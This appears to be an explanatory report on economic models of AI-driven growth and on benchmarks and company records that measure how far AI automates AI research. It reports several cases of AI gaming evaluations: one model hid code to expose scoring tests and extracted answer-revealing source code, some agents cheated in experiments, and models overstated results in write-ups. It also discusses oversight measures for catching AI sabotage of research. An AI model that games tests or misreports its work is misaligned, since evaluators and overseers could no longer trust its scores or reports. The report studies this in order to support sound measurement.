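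In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share c of the economy's costs and the elasticity of substitution is σ, output is multiplied by (1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ)). Their preferred elasticity is 0.3.

| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
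|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Perfect software would therefore raise output by only about 1%. But this calculation leaves out any effect of better software on later research, the effect that people who expect a software intelligence explosion care about.

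Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In one version, machines continue to improve relative to people at the rate seen across US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This second version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the normal rate, so the US economy is not yet on that path.

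Some readers find even the fast version too slow. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in a later draft, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that AI will automate work sooner than it does in the model.

Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version three times, assuming in turn that machines eventually do every task, that 3% of tasks always need people, and that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The first run ends in explosive growth and the second in growth of about 0.5% a year, but their growth rates are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so an evaluator couldn't use output statistics to tell which of these futures was coming.

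The model has two weaknesses that matter here. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum yearly advantage of machines over people in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The model also uses a single process of automation for goods and ideas, so AI can't automate research before the rest of the economy, and the model can't test the view that AI companies will automate their own research first.

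Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, treats research separately and allows the gain from AI to differ between fields. In his model, that gain depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Cancer research and software design could have the same share of tasks automated and gain very different amounts. An evaluator following chip research would need all three quantities, but most tests of AI measure only the first two.

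Weak links slow the benefits of AI more than its dangers because, as Charles Jones points out, an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else might do little for economic growth, but somebody could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) also includes weak links but produces much faster growth. Ege Erdil started the project, and Matthew Barnett contributed to it. The model has three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, which combines the quantity of computing with the quality of the algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in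 the first part. The model assumes a planner who sets investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

In the model from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth under the default settings can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, which Potlogea and Ho call explosive, when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their tasks don't move to others. With these assumptions, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

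GATE's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's, but the remaining human tasks still limit how long fast growth can last. If people move to those tasks and investment keeps up, automating 30% of tasks can multiply output by at most about 2.5, equivalent to five years of 20% growth. After that, growth continues only if AI takes over more tasks. In GATE it does, because investment in computing is enormous and enough computing eventually automates any task. Jones and Tonetti instead tie the speed of automation to its history, which explains much of the difference between the two forecasts.

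The enormous investment is also the best reason to distrust GATE's dates. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest plans at the time, was for $500 billion. Accounting for investors' doubts and the loss of value to competitors lowers the model's figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho are not sure what causes the gap, and they consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

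Some of GATE's omissions make its growth estimates too high. It leaves out the slow spread of new technology between firms and the cost of the robots AI would need to replace people in physical work. Other omissions, such as progress in technologies unrelated to AI, push the estimates down. Epoch AI advises using the model for general patterns and doesn't treat the numbers as its own forecasts. For an evaluator, the most relevant pattern is that growth can speed up well before AI can do everything, so waiting for full automation would be too late.

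GATE is much less useful for comparing the two original candidates. In GATE, software can improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grows by more than about 1,000% a year. So a software intelligence explosion inside a few companies, with little effect elsewhere, can't happen in GATE, just as it can't in Jones and Tonetti's model.

### How fast automation must spread

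In Davidson and colleagues' model, how fast automation must proceed to overcome weak links depends on how fast AI labour grows, because a larger supply of AI work makes the remaining human work scarcer.

A simple case gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose all tasks are equally important, the human workforce is constant, and people move to whatever tasks are left. AI labour then adds as much to growth as it would without bottlenecks if the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks grows at (1−σ) times the growth rate of AI labour. If AI labour doubles every year and AI starts with 20% of tasks, it needs to reach these shares:

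| Elasticity between tasks | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.61 | 42% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 92% |

Past automation was far slower than the rates required in the table. On Jones and Tonetti's rough figures, machines did 33% of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks grew by about 3% a year. The required rate is 31% a year at an elasticity of 0.61 and 62% at 0.3. If AI spreads through the economy at close to the historical pace, weak links will hold growth back for decades, however plentiful AI labour becomes.

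AI research could be different. Tadepalli's central estimate was that better software alone reduces the share of research work that needs people by about 69% a year. A more cautious estimate from the same data, which includes shorter tasks, is about 37%. Either rate would be fast enough at an elasticity of 0.61, but both estimates rely on a small number of timed tasks. Bottlenecks therefore seem more likely to delay explosive growth in the wider economy than to stop AI from speeding up its own research.

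Evaluators could check whether automation is keeping pace in a sector by measuring AI's share of the sector's spending on work, including wages and the cost of running AI. In the simple case above, this share stays constant if AI takes over tasks at the required speed. It falls if the human bottlenecks are tightening, even while the number of automated tasks continues to rise. For AI research, the companies would have to provide the figure.

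## Testing whether AI can do AI research

Anyone with access to a model can test how well it does research, without figures from the company that made it. In several tests, AI agents (models that use tools and run code over many steps) have beaten human experts at research tasks that are scored automatically. Agents do much worse when they have to invent a method or decide what is worth studying.

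### How a research test works

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, has most parts of a typical test. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a version for agents. The task is to train a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The environment contains a training script and chips to run it on. Agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed record is 2,600. They know a better method exists but have to find it on their own. A program can score the result by running the new method and counting the steps.

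The evaluator also has to set a budget of time, money or computing, and choose something to compare the result with. A step count means little by itself, so evaluators often convert it into a share of a known improvement. An agent that cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,945, for example, would have achieved half of the known improvement to 2,600.

Whether AI agents or human experts score higher on a test of AI research can depend on how much time they have. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from 2024, METR gave both groups the same starting solutions, the same chips and the same way to check their scores. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, which on its own would have suggested that AI was already better at this work. With 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

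### Engineering, replication and debugging

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list a dozen tests and experiments in which a program or another model does the scoring. These are some of the main kinds:

| Kind of test | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | MLE-Bench | Enter 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle |
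| Optimisation under a time limit | RE-Bench | Improve working solutions to seven engineering problems |
| Replication | CORE-Bench | Reproduce published studies from their code and data |
| Post-training | PostTrainBench | Train small language models to answer questions better |
| Method design | MLS-Bench | Change a limited part of a machine-learning system so that it works better |

Replication is the easiest of these to interpret, because the original researchers have already chosen the question and the method. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now replicate research far better than they did two years ago. For a harder test, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five prominent conference papers and removed the method from each, keeping the data, the scoring code and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older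 methods in only 1 of 15 evaluations. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do, but later tests have found a similar gap between reproducing a method and finding one.

Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It suits automatic tests because an agent can train a small model and get a score within hours. Agents don't always use all the time they have, so in PostTrainBench the testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Without those reminders, a low score might have reflected stopping early rather than poor skill at training.

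Companies can also build tests from their own failures, by giving a model the code and logs from research that went wrong and checking whether it finds the cause. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. These tasks are unusually close to real research, and their answers are unlikely to be online. But outsiders can't check the tasks or the scores.

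### METR's time horizon

Benchmark results as different as a step count in a speedrun and a medal in a data-science competition are hard to combine into one trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which puts different tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take humans. The first version used 170 tasks, and the second, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

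METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. When the curve uses the logarithm of human time, it has this form:

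p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, a 20% chance on an eight-hour task, and an 80% chance on a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

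METR's human completion times are probably too long for judging work inside a company, because its professionals start each task with no background, as a new employee would. An engineer who already knows the project would finish sooner.

When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it compared the trend on the old and new tasks:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
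|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row is the same for both versions partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, changing the tasks was enough to make progress look faster. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty levels.

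The speed-up since 2023 may also be partly due to the scale used to measure time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so its successors passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024.

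Progress didn't slow down much after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes about nine months later. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every 110 days, but this is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on only two models, both with wide margins of error.

### Models that outrun the tasks

METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For models that strong, the result depends on a handful of tasks and on estimates of how long those tasks would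 take people.

These guesses could bias the result in either direction. METR (2026) calculated in March that noise in the human times probably inflates the best models' 50% horizons. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times are all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

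So the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the rate since 2023. That hardly matters in a forecast for 2035, but it could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards.

Cheating has made these measurements even less certain. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to expose the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

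In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs clearly useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which people did better than the models. The result on designing evaluations is more relevant here because that work is part of AI research.

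### Tests of invention

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where the human method saved 690 steps, those shares would mean saving about 104 and 14 steps.

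Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. In a company that relied on such reports, this could do more damage than the weak methods, because people would have to repeat the experiments to find out which claims were true.

Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its 2% may partly reflect those limits. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% is probably the better guide to what AI could do at the time.

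Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a much less defined job. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 to spend on using the model, extra money for chips and full internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

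The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete documents. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

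The agents made mistakes when those hypotheses had problems. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small experiments with artificial data, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded the papers, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

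The agents could send drafts to a copy of the model that acted as a referee. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The referee's rejections don't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it, because both papers were bad and the referee might not have recognised a good one.

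A second run on the table question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, had most of the same faults. The agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. More fundamentally, the study has no human baseline, because nobody gave a researcher new to the question the same six days. It instead compares agents with the standard of a top conference, which few people could meet in a week either.

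### Why Anthropic's automated researchers did better

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, looks far more capable in an August study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had agents reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

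For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score was based on how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. These fractions were combined using the geometric mean, so with two benchmarks, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, so agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest.

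The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each of the ten faults. The best method for each fault closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Sycophancy had the lowest figure and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success, had the highest. The improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

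For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents did so dozens of times. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct, but see it as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and AI searching for methods. Cost is another reason to divide it this way, since five agents at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting chips, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours.

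The most obvious difference from the shadow evaluations is the feedback. Anthropic's agents learned about every half hour whether an idea had worked. The agents writing conference papers got long reviews that mixed fatal objections with trivial ones, and they had to decide which mattered. People had also done more of the thinking in advance for Anthropic's agents, by choosing the faults and building benchmarks that measured them.

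Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because Epoch AI could also express its results as a number, and the models still fell far short. In Epoch AI's test, the models had to match a finished method that its inventors had presumably tested and refined, while Anthropic's agents only had to beat ideas that nobody had tried yet. The agents might have looked less impressive if Chen and colleagues had compared them with the best published method for each fault. Their search may also have been easier, since many known techniques can reduce sycophancy a little, and combining and tuning them could be enough for a good score.

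### Research results in the newest system cards

AI companies publish a system card or model card describing the abilities and risks of each major model. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes a summary by METR of the model's research abilities. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on the model's performance on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These views date from 23 September, before METR finished its longer study inside Anthropic, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

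The model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon is less informative. Google DeepMind sets one capability threshold for automating AI research and another for accelerating it. The card lists both as "not reached", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. That may well be true, but without a score, readers can't tell whether the model is close to either threshold or whether the gap has narrowed since the last model.

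Cards can also leave out the most relevant evidence. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this. Saving weeks of work on a real project is arguably better evidence of research ability than most benchmark scores.

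### How much warning the tests give

If the doubling time stays steady, an evaluator can estimate when AI will manage longer projects. A working month is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 more times to reach one month. That would take about 15 months at the rate since 2023, or 10 months at the rate since 2024. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

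Checking such a forecast gets harder as the tasks get longer. Somebody has to work for a month to measure how long a month-long task takes. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its researchers, one attempt would cost about $25,000, and METR would want several attempts at many tasks. AI companies might release one or two more models before the results were ready.

Tests can measure speed instead of success, which still works when every model can finish the task. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in 8 hours with Claude Opus 4.6.

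The invention tests have the opposite problem, because current models score near the bottom. Evaluators can't extrapolate a trend from grades of 1 and 2 out of 6, and the next model might get a 2 or a 5. Epoch AI's measure is better in this respect, since evaluators would see a rise from 15% to 40% of a human gain well before AI matched people. They could also see partial progress in shadow evaluations by grading each stage separately. Agents already do well at forming hypotheses and running experiments, so the first sign of progress might be an agent that abandons a failing approach on its second day and finds a better one.

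Invention tests also become less useful quickly, because newer models may already know the answer. Epoch AI later tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and the improvement could have come from greater ability or from knowing part of the answer. Unpublished papers avoid this problem, but only until their authors publish them. To measure a yearly trend, an evaluator would need a steady supply of unpublished work and authors willing to spend days grading.

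Most tests also cover only part of an AI researcher's job. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found that benchmarks mainly measure software engineering and rarely cover coming up with research ideas or deciding which to pursue. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a first list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, grouped into six categories. It also rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. The ratings are only its staff's judgements, but evaluators could use the list to see which tasks have no test.

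Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a test of whether AI can choose between research ideas. The AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This skill is useful when computing power is scarce, because a company can avoid running the worse experiment. But someone had already proposed both ideas and decided how to measure success. Opus 4.8's agents failed at a later stage, when their own ideas stopped working and they had no list of alternatives.

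How much this gap matters depends on where AI progress comes from. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it requires open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving scores on known measures. If it comes mostly from improving scores, agents like Anthropic's could greatly speed up AI development even if they never write a good conference paper, and the tests on which models already score near the maximum were the ones to watch. If new ideas matter more, evaluators should put more weight on the 15%. A company could help settle this by counting how many of the changes that improved its latest model began as attempts to raise an existing score.

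## What company records show about AI in AI research

A company can have a model that does well on research tests and still do research at about the same speed as before. Its staff may not trust the model with important work, checking the results may take as long as doing the work, or experiments may have to wait for chips.

If AI speeds up research, people inside an AI company will probably notice first, because outsiders mostly have to judge by the models it releases. METR (2026) pointed out in July that faster growth in capabilities is a lagging measure, since nobody can observe it until a model has the new abilities. Records of how a company uses its time, money and chips can give earlier evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both published some of these records in 2026, though they chose which ones to publish.

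### Fourteen things to record

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measures, most of which only the companies can collect.

| Group | Automation and speed | Mainly oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tests; scores of AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; gains in compute efficiency | How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour |
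| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of computing; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval | |

The oversight measures are for finding out whether people can still catch AI's errors and sabotage as it does more of the work.

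A company could measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that sorts what is on their screens into activities, such as designing experiments or reviewing an agent's code. A shift from doing the work to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation, and it would come from real projects. But hours don't measure how much people achieved or how much effort the reviewing took. The software would also miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on the walk home.

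Computing's share of research spending is easier to calculate, because companies already have the accounts. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research staff and $300 million on computing for research, so computing takes 75% of the total. Spending another $100 million on running AI agents that do research would raise the share to 80%, but so would spending it on a bigger training run, which need not involve any automation.

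Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing a company uses to run models for its own staff with the computing it uses to run them for customers. If both double, the company may simply be growing. If only internal use doubles, AI is probably doing more of the research. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the company publishes how it divides its computing, which is among the figures companies least want to share because competitors could learn a lot about their resources from it.

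Compute efficiency measures progress more directly, as the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score. But the computation needed to reach 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best possible score stays at 75%. Like the estimates of r, compute efficiency also counts gains that come from scale alone. Gundlach and others found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

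Research headcount is an ambiguous sign of automation. Companies might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their tasks, but until AI can do all of them, each researcher may become more valuable, so hiring could rise.

Nearly all these measures could also miss the most important change, which is the automation of the last task that still needs people, such as choosing the direction of research. This would barely raise the share of work AI does, but it could speed up research enormously.

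### A list of the tasks in AI research

To report how much of its research AI does, a company needs a list of the tasks that make up that research. Economists who study automation usually take their lists from O\*NET, the US survey of occupations, which covers about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which would describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

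Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. The running phase includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping models available to users. The researchers split a task in two if they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times.

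They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
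| 5 | Does the task with little or no human involvement |

The list could mislead if AI does research differently from people. Epoch AI gives the example of memos, which human researchers write to share their findings but AI systems may not need. AI might take over the research without ever automating that task. Nobody knows which of the sixty tasks AI would have to automate for progress to accelerate sharply.

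### OpenAI's records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, contains some of the most detailed figures so far. OpenAI concluded that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

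By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is roughly one agent running day and night for every researcher. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000.

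These figures measure how long agents run, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. They also cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's agent hours outnumbered its employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August. That figure covers only interactive agents and isn't limited to research staff, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had automated twice as much.

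OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. The increase in technical help is consistent with other records. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. This is good evidence that agents do useful work, because researchers would presumably have kept asking people for help if the agents' answers had been poor.

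Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and hard tasks. However, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out sessions with an unclear outcome. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. On METR's tests, where agents work alone, the best models had already reached time horizons of at least 16 hours.

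OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August than in any other month since January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then. OpenAI expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate as agents take over the easier ones.

An episode at OpenAI shows why an evaluator needs records for the whole company. On 7 August, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra, its strongest model. The following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. An evaluator who followed only the strongest model would have concluded that research had slowed sharply, even though total computing for reinforcement learning had hardly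 changed.

### Anthropic's records

*When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders had previously said 90% or more, but that figure also counted scripts and experimental code.

The records also include some evidence about Claude's judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, released five months later, the figure was 64%.

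But the researchers had chosen badly at all 129 of these moments. At 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A company deciding whether to let AI direct its research would need results from a random sample of moments, because nobody knows in advance which decisions will turn out badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is still useful evidence of a trend, because every model faced the same decisions.

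In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright, set out measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. To measure the first, Anthropic divided its research into 378 task categories and weighted them. The share of work that Claude did with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% to 26%. Campbell reports this as the share that Claude "leads", which sounds much like a 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

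The share of research tasks that AI completes from a general request can rise suddenly even if AI improves steadily, because many tasks may stop needing close direction at about the same time. Until then, those tasks add nothing to the share, even if AI does large parts of them. An average rating across all tasks would also show this earlier progress, so companies should ideally publish both.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the effect on researchers' speed is unclear. Suppose the weights matched researchers' time, and the work that Claude leads no longer took them any time. They would then finish the same work in 74% of the time, making them 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled their speed on the other 74% of the work, which the measure leaves out, they would be 2.7 times as fast.

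### Why 80% of the code doesn't mean five times the speed

With AI writing 80% of the code and people writing the other fifth, research would go five times as fast only if researchers did nothing but write code and the code AI writes took none of their time (Amdahl's law).

Suppose instead that a researcher used to spend 40% of the week writing code and 60% on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI writes 80% of the code, the researcher still has to write the remaining fifth, which takes 8% of the old week. The other work still takes 60%, so the same research takes 68% of the time it used to, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast (1/0.68). The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

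| Coding's share of the old week | Code AI writes | Time spent reviewing it | Speed of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | None | 5 times |
| 40% | 80% | None | 1.5 times |
| 40% | 80% | 8% of the old week | 1.3 times |
| 40% | 100% | None | 1.7 times |

The 40% is only an example, but the limit in the last row applies however good the code is. Reviewing AI output also takes considerable time. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

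The share of code written by AI also exaggerates AI's contribution if much of the extra code has little value. Redwood Research published a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very low value.

The calculation can also understate AI's effect because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. OpenAI's records show agents monitoring runs and solving technical problems, which would reduce the time spent on the other 60% of the work. To apply Amdahl's law properly, an evaluator needs to know how researchers divided their time before AI and how much faster each activity has become.

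### What staff report and what trials find

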